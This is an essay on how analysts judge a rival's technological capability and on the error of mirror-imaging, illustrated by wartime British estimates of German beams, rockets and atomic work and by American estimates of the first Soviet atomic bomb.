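# Capability-gap assumptions in assessing rival technology programmes

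## How analysts judge whether a rival can match a technology

A capability-gap assumption is a belief, held for lack of direct evidence, about how far a rival's technology is ahead of or behind one's own. Governments have relied on such assumptions whenever they judged foreign weapons programmes from outside, and governments and companies now rely on them to judge rival artificial intelligence laboratories. The field that makes these judgements for governments is scientific and technical intelligence, which studies foreign research, weapons and their performance. It began in Britain in September 1939, when the Air Staff took on a physicist, R. V. Jones, to find out what new weapons Germany had. Its most formal product is the intelligence estimate, a written judgement by intelligence agencies about something they cannot observe directly.

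An analyst assessing a rival's programme asks whether the rival can build the technology, how well it will work, and when it will be ready. How well it works can matter as much as whether it exists. Clark's *Scientific and Technical Intelligence Analysis*, a mid-1970s primer by a CIA officer, compares two Soviet anti-aircraft missiles. American analysts knew the SA-2 so thoroughly that their countermeasures made it almost useless on some B-52 raids over North Vietnam. They knew very little about the SA-6, and in 1973 Israel lost large numbers of strike aircraft to Egyptian missile defences that included it. On timing, Jones (1947), in *Scientific Intelligence*, compared his service to a watchdog whose master stops listening if it barks too early and is already in danger if it barks too late.

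Capability also differs from intention, though evidence about one can hint at the other. Clark reasoned that a Soviet missile accurate to within a quarter of a nautical mile would almost surely be meant for American missile silos, and that one accurate to no better than half a mile would probably be meant for cities. Intention is weaker evidence of capability, because a government may badly want a weapon that its engineers cannot make. It may also be able to make a weapon that it does not want.

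Analysts who ask when a rival will match a technology can confuse the capability gap, the lag and the catch-up time. For example, a leader's performance score might rise ten points a year, from 60 in 2020 to 90 in 2023, when a follower reaches 60. The capability gap, the difference between their scores at that moment, is 30 points. The lag is three years, because the leader reached 60 in 2020. The catch-up time, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present score of 90, is still unknown. A follower that also gains ten points a year will need three years. One that gains twenty will need eighteen months, but if the leader keeps its pace, the two will not draw level until 2026, at 120. A follower that runs out of some scarce input at 75 will not reach 90.

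Analysts can in principle measure a rival's lag, because it lies in the past, but they have to forecast its catch-up time. An analyst who concludes that a rival three years behind will take three years to reach the leader's current position is assuming that it will progress as fast as the leader did. Jones, in *The Scientific Intelligencer*, gave a good reason to expect a follower to be faster. Before anyone has built a radically new weapon, most people doubt that it can work, its supporters hesitate to ask for money, and a botched experiment seems to show that the weapon is impossible. A successful demonstration removes all of these obstacles at once. Jones thought that the explosion at Hiroshima helped the Soviet Union as much as anything a spy could have told it. Analysts who expect the scarcity of one input, such as uranium ore or advanced chips, to slow the follower need separate evidence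 for that.

### Four combinations of success and failure

Jones sorted his wartime problems into four cases, according to who had managed to make the weapon. Walker (1967), in *The Mare's Nest*, a book review for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, quotes all four in full and advises fellow analysts to memorize them.

| | The rival succeeds | The rival fails |
|---|---|---|
| Own side succeeds | The normal problem: the analyst's own experts know the weapon and can help to read the evidence | A worry: the analyst has to prove a negative |
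| Own side fails, or does not try | The most interesting case: the evidence has to overcome disbelief at home | No intelligence problem, in Jones's view |

When a rival has nothing comparable to one's own weapon, no single observation can establish that. Analysts have to search every place where the rival might be at work and find nothing in any of them. Jones faced this problem with the German atomic bomb and called it one of the most difficult intelligence exercises. Thorough cover is possible for some targets. By the end of the war, his section and its sources had located about 740 German radar stations in occupied Europe, and ground forces found no more than six others. Laboratories are harder to find because they neither stand in the open nor transmit.

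In peacetime a false estimate can last for years because it is hard to disprove. Clark, who had been an Air Force intelligence officer in the early 1960s, remembered reading every year that the Soviet Union was "probably developing" a pulse-doppler radar for its interceptors, and that it would deploy a computerised air defence network like the American SAGE system. As far as anyone could tell, it had done neither by 1974, but the estimates were still as hard to disprove as they had been ten years before.

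When only the rival has succeeded in building a weapon, domestic experts, whose advice helps most when both sides have it, hinder the assessment. Jones described their prejudice as the belief that "as we have not done something, it is impossible or foolish". Clark observed that the sceptics are often scientists who tried something similar, failed, and then felt obliged to discourage everyone else. The famous example is British disbelief in the German V-2 rocket, but Clark gave a later one. In the early 1960s, parts of the American intelligence community warned that Soviet anti-ship missiles threatened the surface fleet. Few took the warning seriously until such a missile sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967. Clark complained that many defence officials then overreacted and wrote off the whole surface navy as "sitting ducks".

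Jones and Clark disagreed about the case in which neither side has the weapon. Jones saw no problem there and left it off his list of cases in *The Scientific Intelligencer*. Clark found it the most frustrating case. Nobody has built the weapon, so there is no practical experience to limit the speculation, and somebody can change the design whenever an analyst gets near an answer. Clark thought they differed because Jones had been in a war, when nobody had resources to spare for academic questions.

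### Five ways of estimating

Clark counted six sources of information: photographs, signals, human sources, foreign publications, the results of American work, and the laws of physics. Analysts use roughly five methods to interpret this information, and most estimates combine several.

Direct observation, by camera, radio receiver or agent, is the best way to establish whether something exists and what it looks like from outside. In 1961 the Soviet Union began to test a missile that Americans called the SS-8. Air Force analysts quickly concluded that it was even larger than the biggest Soviet missile then known. CIA analysts disagreed, and both groups looked for proof. The dispute did not end completely until 1964, when the SS-8 appeared in a Moscow parade and turned out to be small. Observation cannot show what is inside the casing or what nobody has yet built. Seeing nothing also means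 little if the observer lacks access. German aircraft failed to photograph London between January 1941 and September 1944, so German analysts could conclude nothing from an absence of photographs.

Engineering analysis starts from a system's visible features and works out what it must be able to do. Because the laws of physics are the same in every country, the method is good at ruling designs out, but it is weaker at choosing among several that fit the evidence. Jones gave an example from his own section's work. Each launching site for the German flying bomb had a single fuel store in two separate parts, arranged so that anyone going from one to the other had to walk outside and around a blast wall. This suggested that the two materials had to be kept apart. Hydrogen peroxide and permanganate, which the Germans had already used together in another application, fitted that condition, and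 men used to handling them had joined the flying bomb regiment. The store also held enough peroxide to carry twenty bombs to London, the usual number at a site. Jones's section concluded that a peroxide rocket drove the bomb. The peroxide actually powered only the launching catapult, and the bombs arrived with their tanks already full of an ordinary low-grade fuel.

Counting inputs means adding up a rival's money, skilled people, factories, ore or computer chips, and estimating what they could produce. The count shows the scale of an effort, and sometimes that a project is too expensive to be plausible, but not how well the rival uses what it has. An assumed limit on what the rival can produce is also only as reliable as the data behind it. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), a draft internal review of American estimates since 1960, found this weakness in estimates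 from the later 1960s, which had played down the Soviet missile build-up. The estimators had hypotheses about why the build-up would stop, but no data and little analysis of what constrained the Soviet arms industry.

Projecting from one's own programme is the method that is always to hand. If American engineers needed so many years and such a design, a Soviet team will presumably need something similar. The home programme does prove that the thing is possible, and it supplies one worked example of a route, a cost and a schedule. It contains no information at all about the rival. Clark's cautionary case was the SS-6, an early Soviet intercontinental missile. American missile experts insisted on reading it through American design practice, and so held up an accurate assessment for a number of years. Jones's rule was to treat the home expert as one more source, a spy on the laws of nature whose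 testimony deserves weight and cross-examination, and to leave the final word to somebody else. (Even the home programme can be obscure. Some of Clark's colleagues claimed that information about Soviet research was easier to get than information about American research.)

The fifth method is to obtain an example of the technology and test it. In the autumn of 1940 the British knew how a new German bombing beam worked, but their jamming had no effect because they had measured one of its frequencies wrongly from intercepted signals. They found the mistake only after examining the radio equipment of a German bomber that crashed in England in late November. Testing an object is a more reliable way to learn what it can do than any inference, but it shows only what the rival could make some time ago. It does not show how many more exist, what each one cost or what the rival will make next. A publicly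 released AI model provides similar evidence, because anyone can test it but its developer may have something better that nobody outside has seen.

### Mirror-imaging

When the other four methods yield too little evidence, analysts fall back on what they know of their own country's programme, which tends to lead to a mistake called mirror-imaging. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, defined this as filling gaps in one's knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as the United States would in similar circumstances. The book collects and updates articles that Heuer, a CIA veteran, wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. His example is a sentence that begins "if I were running the Indian Government". He accepted that an analyst with no insight into the other side's thinking may have nothing else to go on, but said the analyst should never put much confidence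 in the result.

The term "mirror-imaging" is older than his book. By December 1976 Team B, a panel of outside critics, had used it to criticise the government's own estimators in the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives*. The panel defined it as attributing to Soviet decision-makers the behaviour one would expect from their American counterparts, and called it "perhaps the single gravest cause" of American misunderstanding of Soviet aims.

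Heuer and Team B both wrote about what a rival wants and how it will behave, and Team B expressly declined to assess the Soviet Union's chances of success. Analysts have the same habit on technical questions, where they may assume a rival shares their own country's technical route, timetable, limits and priorities. It helps to consider these four assumptions separately.

In 1942, British radar experts misjudged a German system by assuming that Germany had taken the same technical route as Britain. German night-fighter control stations each had two large dish aerials, one of them ringed by searchlights. From photographs, Jones's section inferred that one dish followed the British bomber and the other followed the German fighter. The experts replied that the second dish must be a spare, as it would have been in Britain. They knew how hard it was to combine plots from two separate sets accurately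 enough for an interception. The Germans, who built all their radar to a higher standard of accuracy, were doing it.

The same-timetable assumption is that a rival will need as long as we did to develop a technology, so analysts who make it implicitly treat the rival's lag as its catch-up time. This is sometimes about right. Jones, who could watch the laboratories of both sides, was struck by how often they secretly developed the same weapon at almost the same moment. The physical effect behind the hollow charge, which pierces armour, had been known and neglected for some forty years when Britain and Germany began work on it at the same time. Radar and the jet engine were other examples. The assumption is least accurate when the rival already knows that the technology works, because it can then skip the doubts and dead ends that took up much of the leader's time.

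Jones thought scientists assume that a rival faces the same limits because they are tempted to take a failed experiment as evidence of a physical impossibility. Physics has benefited greatly from statements of impossibility, such as that no signal travels faster than light, which he called "principles of impotence". British service laboratories spent eighteen years trying materials for infra-red detectors, including lead sulphide, and found none that responded beyond a wavelength of about 1.8 microns. In 1944 Jones's section proved that the Germans had lead sulphide cells that responded up to 3.5 microns. The Germans made the same kind of mistake about radar. They believed that radio valves could not generate centimetre waves, and changed their minds only when they recovered a centimetric set from a British aircraft.

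The same-priorities assumption is the one closest to Heuer's own definition. In 1977 American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, tended to dismiss it, reasoning that Pretoria had no enemy against whom a nuclear bomb would be useful. South Africa went on to build a small nuclear arsenal, which it later dismantled. Corrado (2023), in *Biases blind us to the risk of Chinese military intervention in Korea*, finds the same error in 1950, when Americans could not imagine that China, worn out by civil war, would fight a nuclear-armed superpower. A country's priorities also affect which weapons it builds. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) traces the Soviet Union's comparatively small bomber force to the lack of a Russian tradition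 of long-range aviation. Until 1960, Soviet missiles belonged to the Ground Forces, which had no interest in striking another continent.

Mirror-imaging can lead analysts to underestimate or overestimate a rival. They underestimate it when their own country has failed at a technology or sees no use for a weapon, as with the infra-red cells and the South African test site. Overestimates occur when their own country has built something and is pleased with it. Analysts wrongly inferred a Soviet copy of SAGE, for example, because they supposed that the Soviet Union would want what the United States had wanted. Because the direction of the error depends on the history of the analysts' own country, they cannot correct it by adding a standard margin of caution.

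More reporting does not reliably correct an analyst's mistaken assumptions. Heuer distinguished analysis that follows an agreed procedure, such as rating a division's combat readiness, from analysis that depends mainly on the analyst's own picture of how things work. Better data improve the first kind. In the second, he thought, analysts tend to form the picture first and then select the evidence that fits, so extra detail mainly makes them more confident. He cited Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five failures to foresee a surprise attack. In all five, analysts kept the prevailing strategic assumption when specific reports of preparations contradicted it.

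Worst-case analysis can look like mirror-imaging but needs different treatment. It estimates what a rival could have if everything unseen had gone its way. This is useful in planning when missing a threat would do far more harm than preparing for one that never comes, but it becomes an error when somebody presents the result as likely. Clark's office once had to investigate whether the Soviet Union was developing giant ultraviolet lasers, 25,000 miles up, to destroy American warheads in flight. The project would have cost more than the Apollo programme. This was not mirror-imaging, because the United States had no such weapon. A senior official at another agency had proposed the idea, and analysts spent a good deal of time concluding that the lasers did not exist. Clark called the general tendency to exaggerate threats the Anak syndrome, after the biblical scouts who came back from Canaan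 reporting giants, and thought contractors were especially prone to it because bad news sells.

Prejudice about a rival's competence differs from mirror-imaging, which assumes that the rival is like the home side. If the home side had already built a weapon, a mirror-imaging analyst would accept that the rival could build it too, but an analyst who thinks the rival's engineers are second-rate would still say it could not. Even when one side's experts are better overall, that is a poor guide to whether the other side can build a particular weapon. Jones believed that British experts were more often than not better than their German counterparts in their own fields, yet they were repeatedly wrong about what Germany had built.

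### The false-consensus experiments

Psychologists have measured something similar to mirror-imaging in the laboratory. *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) reports four studies, all with Stanford undergraduates. In the first, 320 students each read one of four short stories that ended in a choice, such as whether to let a supermarket use their unguarded remarks in a television commercial. They estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option, then said what they would do themselves. Averaged over the stories, students who favoured the first option estimated that 65.7 per cent of their peers would choose it, while students who favoured the second estimated that 48.5 per cent would choose the first.

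In the second study, 80 students placed themselves in one of two categories for each of a long list of traits, tastes and expectations, and estimated how many college students belonged in each category. On 32 of the 34 usable items, students who placed themselves in a category thought it was more common than the other students did. The difference was largest for political expectations, such as whether anyone would soon use a nuclear weapon in war, and negligible for everyday activities like watching television.

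The last two studies tested whether this was an artefact of hypothetical questions. In the first, the researchers asked 104 students to imagine an experimenter asking them to walk round the campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Those who said they would do it guessed that 61.4 per cent of their peers would agree, while those who said they would refuse guessed 30.4 per cent. In the second, the researchers actually asked 80 other students to do it. The 48 who agreed guessed that 62.2 per cent of their peers would, and the 32 who refused guessed 33.0 per cent.

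In that last study, 60 per cent of the students actually agreed, so those who agreed had guessed almost exactly right. The effect is the difference between the two groups' guesses, so people who happen to resemble the majority can show it and still be accurate. Likewise, an analyst whose country happens to resemble the rival will look shrewd.

In three experiments, Krueger (1994) found that people gave their own choices too much weight when estimating what others would choose, even when they had other statistics to use. Giving them some weight is arguably reasonable, since a sample of one is better than nothing, but if that were the only reason, the bias should fade as better information arrives. By 1994, more than a hundred studies had found a link between people's own characteristics and their estimates of how common those characteristics are.

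Ross and colleagues studied students, not intelligence analysts. The students guessed what other students much like themselves would choose, with no file of reports to read and no reviewer to satisfy. The experiments make it likely that analysts start with the same tendency to assume others would choose as they would, and Krueger's results suggest that giving them more facts will not remove it. We cannot tell from these experiments how strong the tendency is in a finished estimate, or how it affects judgments about what somebody can build.

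The 1977 internal review found Team B's alternative view "asserted, not documented", and a Senate committee objected in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* that the panel represented only one segment of opinion. But the review partly upheld Team B's charge that American estimators were mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival thinks as they do. The estimators had supposed that Soviet leaders, like American ones, wanted enough missiles to guarantee retaliation and would settle for rough parity. Documents available at the time showed that Moscow had considered that doctrine under Khrushchev and dropped it in the mid-1960s. The reviewers rejected the charge on anti-submarine warfare and directed-energy weapons, where the estimators had discussed how the Soviet approach differed from the American one and had disagreed with Team B because of their own analysis.

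## British estimates of German weapons, 1939 to 1945

Jones had been at the Air Ministry for eight days when Hitler made a speech that seemed to threaten Britain with a secret weapon. The speech had been mistranslated, and Hitler was talking about his air force as a whole, but Jones still had to search the intelligence files for new German weapons. The files were vague. He reported that Britain should take a few possibilities seriously, including gliding bombs, pilotless aircraft, long-range guns and rockets.

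In November 1939 an anonymous correspondent sent the British naval attaché in Oslo a long account of German projects. It described two kinds of radar, large rockets and an experimental station at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. Many people in London argued that the Germans must have planted it, because no single person could know so much. Most of the account was accurate. Jones decided to trust it, and its passage on radio range-finding later helped him get one German bombing system jammed on the first night the Luftwaffe relied on it.

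### The Knickebein beams

In the spring of 1940 Jones began to suspect that German bombers could follow radio beams to targets in England at night. A document from a bomber brought down in March mentioned a beacon called Knickebein ("crooked leg"), and a diary from another aircraft in the same unit contained the same word. According to the US National Security Agency, a decrypted message then convinced him that a Knickebein transmitter stood at Cleves, near the Dutch border. Secret agents had not reported the system, although its two aerials were a hundred feet high and stood on turntables three hundred feet across. Jones called this a telling failure in a lecture that the Royal Air Force Historical Society (1987) published.

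Knickebein guided German bombers with radio beams. A pilot flew along one beam until a second crossed it, then dropped his bombs. R. V. Jones worked out the beams' frequency range from the aircraft that used them. An intercepted message showed that one German air corps could use Knickebein. All of the corps's bombers were Heinkel 111s, and the British already knew what radios a Heinkel carried. The likely receiver was the set that pilots used for landing in poor visibility, which meant that the beams lay between 28 and 35 megacycles per second.

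A leading authority on radio propagation, who worked outside intelligence, looked at the same facts and said Jones must be wrong, because he believed a short-wave beam could not bend far enough round the curve of the earth for a bomber over England to receive it. He proposed another explanation, which Jones thought the evidence plainly ruled out. Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, was also sceptical at first, but he passed the matter on to the Air Minister. The expert's opinion nearly led the Air Ministry to cancel the flight Jones had arranged to search for the beams, and it went ahead only because Churchill personally ordered it.

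*The Blitz*, a chapter from a history of the wartime RAF, describes a flight on the evening of 21 June 1940, when an Anson aircraft took off from Wyton in Huntingdonshire with a receiver of a type used by the American police. The pilot had only a vague idea of the purpose, but he knew that he was to look for a signal on 30, 31.5 or 33 megacycles. The wireless operator soon heard loud dashes on 30. About twenty miles beyond Wyton the dashes merged into a continuous note as the aircraft entered a beam less than half a mile wide. The beam led back towards western Germany and, in the other direction, passed over Derby, where Rolls-Royce made aircraft engines.

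By the time the Germans began heavy night bombing, the British had jammers ready, some built from hospital diathermy sets. For more than two months, many bombs meant for London fell in open country.

The expert had been wrong about his own subject, so better information about Germany would not have corrected him, but a single flight did. According to *The Battle of Britain*, a chapter of the British official history of home defence, Jones got the flight by arguing that he might be mistaken, but that if he was right the danger was too great to excuse a failure to check. He could not use that argument about the rocket three years later, because no flight could measure its weight.

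### Estimates of the long-range rocket

For three years after the Oslo letter, the British heard almost nothing more about rockets. In late 1942, an agent sent the first of three reports of rocket trials on the Baltic coast. Jones wanted to collect more facts before raising an alarm, because nobody knew enough to choose a countermeasure. War Office intelligence thought the danger too serious to keep to itself and told the Vice-Chief of the Imperial General Staff, who circulated a paper to his colleagues in April 1943. The government then appointed a junior minister, Duncan Sandys, to lead an investigation.

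Over the next sixteen months, estimates of the rocket's weight rose as high as 100 tons and then fell back to roughly where they had begun. Most of the figures below come from two more chapters of the official history, *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons* and *The Long-Range Rocket*. The 1943 figure for Jones's section comes from Air Scientific Intelligence's *Miracle Weapons* (1943).

| Date | Who made the estimate | Total weight (tons) | Warhead (tons) |
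|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 1943 | War Office paper | about 9½ | 1¼ |
| 14 May 1943 | Sandys | 70 | up to 10 |
| 26 June 1943 | Jones's section | 40–80 | none given in the summary |
| 28 June 1943 | Sandys | 60–100 | 2–8 of explosive |
| Early November 1943 | Scientists under Sir Stafford Cripps | 60–70 | 10 |
| 16 July 1944 | Jones | none given | 3–7 |
| 10 August 1944 | Jones | about 12 | about 1 |
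| Actual V-2 | | 12.7 | about 1 |

The first estimate was close to correct on the rocket's weight, but only by luck. It described a rocket 95 feet long, fired from a projector about 100 yards long, and was apparently based on the unstated assumption that the rocket used solid fuel.

In June 1943, photographs of Peenemünde showed objects that looked like rockets. According to Jones in *The Scientific Intelligencer*, they were about 45 feet long and nearly 6 feet across, and British experts estimated their weight at about 80 tons by assuming that they were half steel and half cordite, a solid propellant. The only practicable rockets the experts knew burned cordite inside a steel case. The case had to be thick enough to withstand the full pressure of the burning gases, so at best half of the rocket's weight could be propellant. The experts assumed that nobody would build such a heavy rocket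 to deliver a small bomb, so they supposed that it must carry about 10 tons of explosive.

The Ministry of Home Security estimated that a ten-ton warhead might kill six hundred people, based on a two-and-a-half-ton bomb that had killed eighty in a London suburb in 1941. In another calculation, one rocket an hour for thirty days might in theory kill 108,000 people. By the early autumn of 1943 the government had plans to move 100,000 Londoners to safer areas. According to Hunt's *Lost In Space*, the Home Secretary urged the War Cabinet in July 1944 to start evacuating a million. V-2s killed 2,754 people in Britain over the whole campaign.

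Others concluded from the same 80-ton estimate that the rocket did not exist. Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, told ministers on 29 June 1943 that he could not believe the Germans would spend their effort on something so unwieldy and technically implausible. He thought the story was probably a cover for something else, perhaps a flying bomb. The Germans had left the objects at Peenemünde in the open without camouflage, which he took as further evidence of a hoax.

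Sandys replied that a successful hoax would lead the British to bomb Peenemünde, which the Germans would hardly want if the station was valuable. Jones had found evidence that it was a real research station in a circular from a minor clerk at the German Air Ministry, which told experimental stations how to apply for petrol coupons. The address list seemed to be in order of importance, and Peenemünde came above stations that the British already knew to be important. The clerk could hardly have expected his circular to reach London. Jones told the ministers that the case for the rocket was rather stronger than his case for the beams had been in 1940. They agreed to bomb Peenemünde, and Bomber Command did so on the night of 17 August.

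### How liquid fuel changed the arithmetic

A liquid-fuel rocket does not need a thick steel case. It burns its fuel in a small chamber, and only that chamber has to withstand the pressure. Thin tanks can hold the fuel itself, provided that a pump forces it into the chamber. The saving in weight matters because a rocket's speed depends on how much of its starting weight is fuel. If gravity and air resistance are left out, the rocket equation gives the speed when the fuel runs out:

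final speed = exhaust speed × ln (weight at take-off ÷ weight with the fuel gone)

The comparison below is illustrative, and no wartime committee calculated it in this form. The V-2 figures come from *The A-4 Rocket*, an appendix to the official history based on German sources (A-4 was the German army's name for the V-2). The other column describes the experts' steel-and-cordite rocket. Its exhaust speed is assumed to equal the V-2's, which is probably too high for cordite, and its warhead is included in the half that is not propellant.

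| | V-2 | Assumed solid-fuel rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at take-off | 12.7 tons | 80 tons |
| Weight with the fuel gone | 3.9 tons | 40 tons |
| Ratio of the two | 3.26 | 2 |
| Natural logarithm of the ratio | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| Exhaust speed | 6,700 feet per second | 6,700 feet per second |
| Final speed before losses | about 7,900 feet per second | about 4,600 feet per second |

The real V-2 reached 3,600 miles per hour, or 5,280 feet per second. It lost the other 2,600 or so mainly to gravity and air resistance during a burn of just over a minute. The solid-fuel rocket would have been slower than that even if it had lost nothing. With the V-2's losses it would have reached about 2,000 feet per second. Since range grows roughly with the square of speed, it would have flown about a seventh as far. (A cordite motor would burn faster and lose less to gravity, so the real penalty might have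 been smaller.)

Making a solid-fuel rocket bigger does not increase its range unless the ratio of its fuelled weight to its empty weight also rises. To reach London from France, such a rocket would have needed a second stage or a push from some kind of gun. British scientists insisted that the German rocket must have one or the other, and most favoured a giant mortar. Photographs showed rockets with wide fins that would have been awkward to fit into a mortar, but the search for mortars continued and wasted a good deal of effort. The V-2 took off under its own power from a simple platform.

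British rocket scientists had paid little attention to liquid fuel, although research on it was public. Hermann Oberth had published a treatise on the subject in Germany in 1923. The American Robert Goddard had launched a rocket burning petrol and liquid oxygen in 1926 and published a paper on liquid-fuel rockets in 1936. Some German officers had once shared the British view. In January 1932 the head of the German army's ballistics section reported that "the only practical propellant at the moment is still black powder". Walter Dornberger, the artillery officer who ran the rocket work, persuaded him to let research on liquid fuel continue. Two small liquid-fuel rockets flew in 1934, and a V-2 flew about 120 miles along its intended course in October 1942.

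British scientists learned about liquid rocket fuels from I. Lubbock, a fuel expert at the Asiatic Petroleum Company, who had seen them, and a pump used to feed them, on a visit to the United States in the late summer of 1943. Within days of returning to Britain, he sketched a liquid-fuel rocket of the size photographed at Peenemünde. Ten of the eleven members of a scientific committee then agreed that a single-stage rocket of that size could carry between one and five tons for 200 miles, or up to fifteen tons for 130 miles. This made the rocket credible, but its weight remained uncertain, and in early November the scientists under Cripps were still describing one of 60 to 70 tons. Cherwell, also thinking of a sixty-ton weapon, still expected that the rocket would turn out not to exist.

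The breakthrough came when a test rocket from Peenemünde crashed in Sweden on 13 June 1944. British officers who examined the remains noticed a pump that seemed to be lubricated by the fuel passing through it. Jones and his colleagues remembered from elementary textbooks that one process for liquefying gases works this way, and concluded that the rocket burned its fuel with liquid oxygen. This gave them a way to test their hundreds of reports from agents and prisoners, many of which were bogus. Only five mentioned liquid oxygen, and all five gave surprisingly light weights for the rocket and its warhead. On 10 August Jones reported a total weight of about 12 tons, with a one-ton warhead. Other experts disputed this until engineers at Farnborough had reconstructed the crashed rocket.

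### A bad bargain that Germany made anyway

Cherwell and others also doubted the rocket because they judged, correctly, that it would be a poor use of German resources. Hill (1948), the wartime head of Britain's air defences, compared the V-2 with the V-1 flying bomb in *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command*, a dispatch published in The Gazette. The V-2 delivered about the same weight of explosive but took twenty times the productive effort, and each one took as much effort to build as six or seven fighters. Walker, the CIA reviewer, noted that even when most of the evidence was in, the British still found it hard to believe that Germany would use such an expensive way to deliver one ton.

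Hitler shared some of the British critics' doubts about the German rocket. In 1943 he dreamed that it would never reach England, and its one-ton warhead was far smaller than the ten tons or so he wanted. Dornberger and the engineer Wernher von Braun changed his mind with a report, a lecture and a film of a successful launch, and on 25 July he ordered as many rockets as possible. Army officers had started the rocket project because the Treaty of Versailles had left them short of long-range artillery, and by 1943 Hitler also badly needed a response to Allied bombing. British critics were right about how a sensible government would use the steel and labour, but they treated this as evidence of what the German government was doing.

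Even after estimating the rocket's weight correctly, the British made one last mistake. On 6 September 1944, as Allied armies overran northern France and Belgium, the Vice-Chiefs of Staff concluded that London should no longer expect rocket attacks. An intelligence officer at the air defence headquarters pointed out that, given their known range, rockets fired from western Holland could still reach the city. On 8 September, a rocket fired from near The Hague killed three people in Chiswick.

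### The German atomic bomb

The Allies' own atomic bomb project was going well, and they had to find out whether Germany's was too, a problem that Jones called a worry. They had reason to fear that it was. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, Werner Heisenberg and other leading physicists had stayed in Germany, and from 1940 Germany controlled a Norwegian plant that made heavy water. A reactor that uses heavy water to slow neutrons can run on natural uranium and produce plutonium for a bomb.

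Early signs of German nuclear work led the Allies to attack the Norwegian heavy-water plant. The attacks cut off an important input to one route to a bomb, but they did not show whether Germany was enriching uranium elsewhere.

The Alsos mission, an American-led team of soldiers and scientists, followed the advancing armies to learn how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. In late November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read papers left behind by Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to making one. In April 1945, at Haigerloch in south-western Germany, the mission found the cave that had housed Heisenberg's last experimental reactor. The reactor had never sustained a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team had achieved one in Chicago in December 1942,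 so Germany was more than two years behind on that measure.

In late 1944 the Allies learned that the German atomic bomb project they had been racing to beat was barely active. The German army had decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and had given up control of the research. Jones passed on a German expert's explanation that the loss of heavy water had prevented an experiment that might have convinced the Germans a bomb was possible. This explanation fits the dates badly, because saboteurs first wrecked the heavy water plant in February 1943, after the decision not to build a bomb. The shortage probably did slow work on the reactor.

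### Whether experts should have the final word

Jones held that analysts should treat the home expert as only one more source. When an expert contradicted the other sources, analysts should first recheck their own evidence, and question the expert only if that evidence still looked conclusive. He wanted independent scientists who knew intelligence work to decide, and thought this was the main argument for a separate scientific intelligence organisation.

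Knickebein supports the rule well, but the rocket supports it less well than Jones's lecture suggests. In the lecture he compared the experts' estimate of an 80-ton rocket with a 10-ton warhead to his own estimate of 12 tons and one ton, as though the two had competed throughout. But in June 1943 his own section, Air Scientific Intelligence, put the weight at 40 to 80 tons, and Hunt writes that Jones at first allowed for a warhead of up to ten tons. As late as 16 July 1944 he was still suggesting a warhead of three to seven tons, based on craters. If Jones had had the final word in 1943, the Cabinet would have been given much the same weight. His section was right that the rocket existed and that Peenemünde was genuine because it had German evidence on both points, but it had no good evidence of the weight until it received the wreckage.

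Lubbock, who showed the British that a liquid-fuel rocket was practicable, is also a problem for Jones's rule because he was a technical expert. The government had first consulted the people who built British rockets, which burned cordite. It might have done better to consult a wider range of experts. Jones admitted that the experts alone had sometimes been right, but he gave no examples, so his account cannot show how often following his rule would have made an estimate worse.

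Jones blamed the 1943 scare partly on the War Office's intelligence section, which had read the early reports correctly and then, in his phrase, barked too soon. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons* calls its decision to warn early as legitimate as his decision to wait. The early alarm led to some badly inflated figures, but also to Sandys's investigation, and Sandys pressed for the raid on Peenemünde against Cherwell's objections. Jones thought the raid and the changes that followed it delayed the Germans by several months. Dornberger, who had his own reputation to protect, put the delay in research and development at four to six weeks.

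Walker blamed much of the trouble on organisation. Jones lacked authority outside the Air Ministry and was often at odds with the War Office, and Sandys had authority only over the rocket. Walker also blamed Cherwell's jealousy of Sandys. That claim comes from the book he was reviewing, by David Irving, whom an English court later found to have distorted historical evidence. Cherwell may well have resented Sandys, but he also had a technical reason for his doubts, and many people who had no quarrel with Sandys also pictured a sixty-ton rocket.

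Much of what people know about these cases comes from Jones. Goodchild (2013), in *R. V. Jones and the Birth of Scientific Intelligence*, compared Jones's accounts with documents from the time and argued that many more people and organisations did the work than Jones suggested. Weaver, in *A Most Enigmatic War*, a review of Goodchild's book based on this research, thought Goodchild sometimes went to great pains to discredit Jones. But she agreed with Jones that there was a prejudice against whatever Britain had not yet done, and found it particularly clear in the early assessments of German rockets.

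## The first Soviet atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949

After the war, the Americans who had tracked the German atomic bomb project turned to the Soviet one. In Jones's classification this was the normal problem, because both sides succeeded. Many of the analysts were physicists and engineers from the Manhattan District, which had built the American bomb, so they knew as well as almost anyone how to make one. In 1948 and 1949 they judged mid-1953 to be the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

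### The estimates in order

Most of the estimates came from the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates, which combined the judgements of other agencies, or from a joint committee chaired by the CIA. The table is based on the documents themselves and on *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), an article by a CIA historian.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
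|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | none given |
| 15 December 1947 | almost certainly not before 1951 | none given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 1 July 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

Steury observes that these judgements became more precise and less accurate. In October 1946 the analysts, who called their work "at best educated guesswork", gave a range of 1950 to 1953. The test came in August 1949, four months before that range began. By July 1948 they had replaced the range with two dates, mid-1950, which they called only remotely possible, and mid-1953, which they thought most probable. The first was about ten months too late and the second nearly four years too late.

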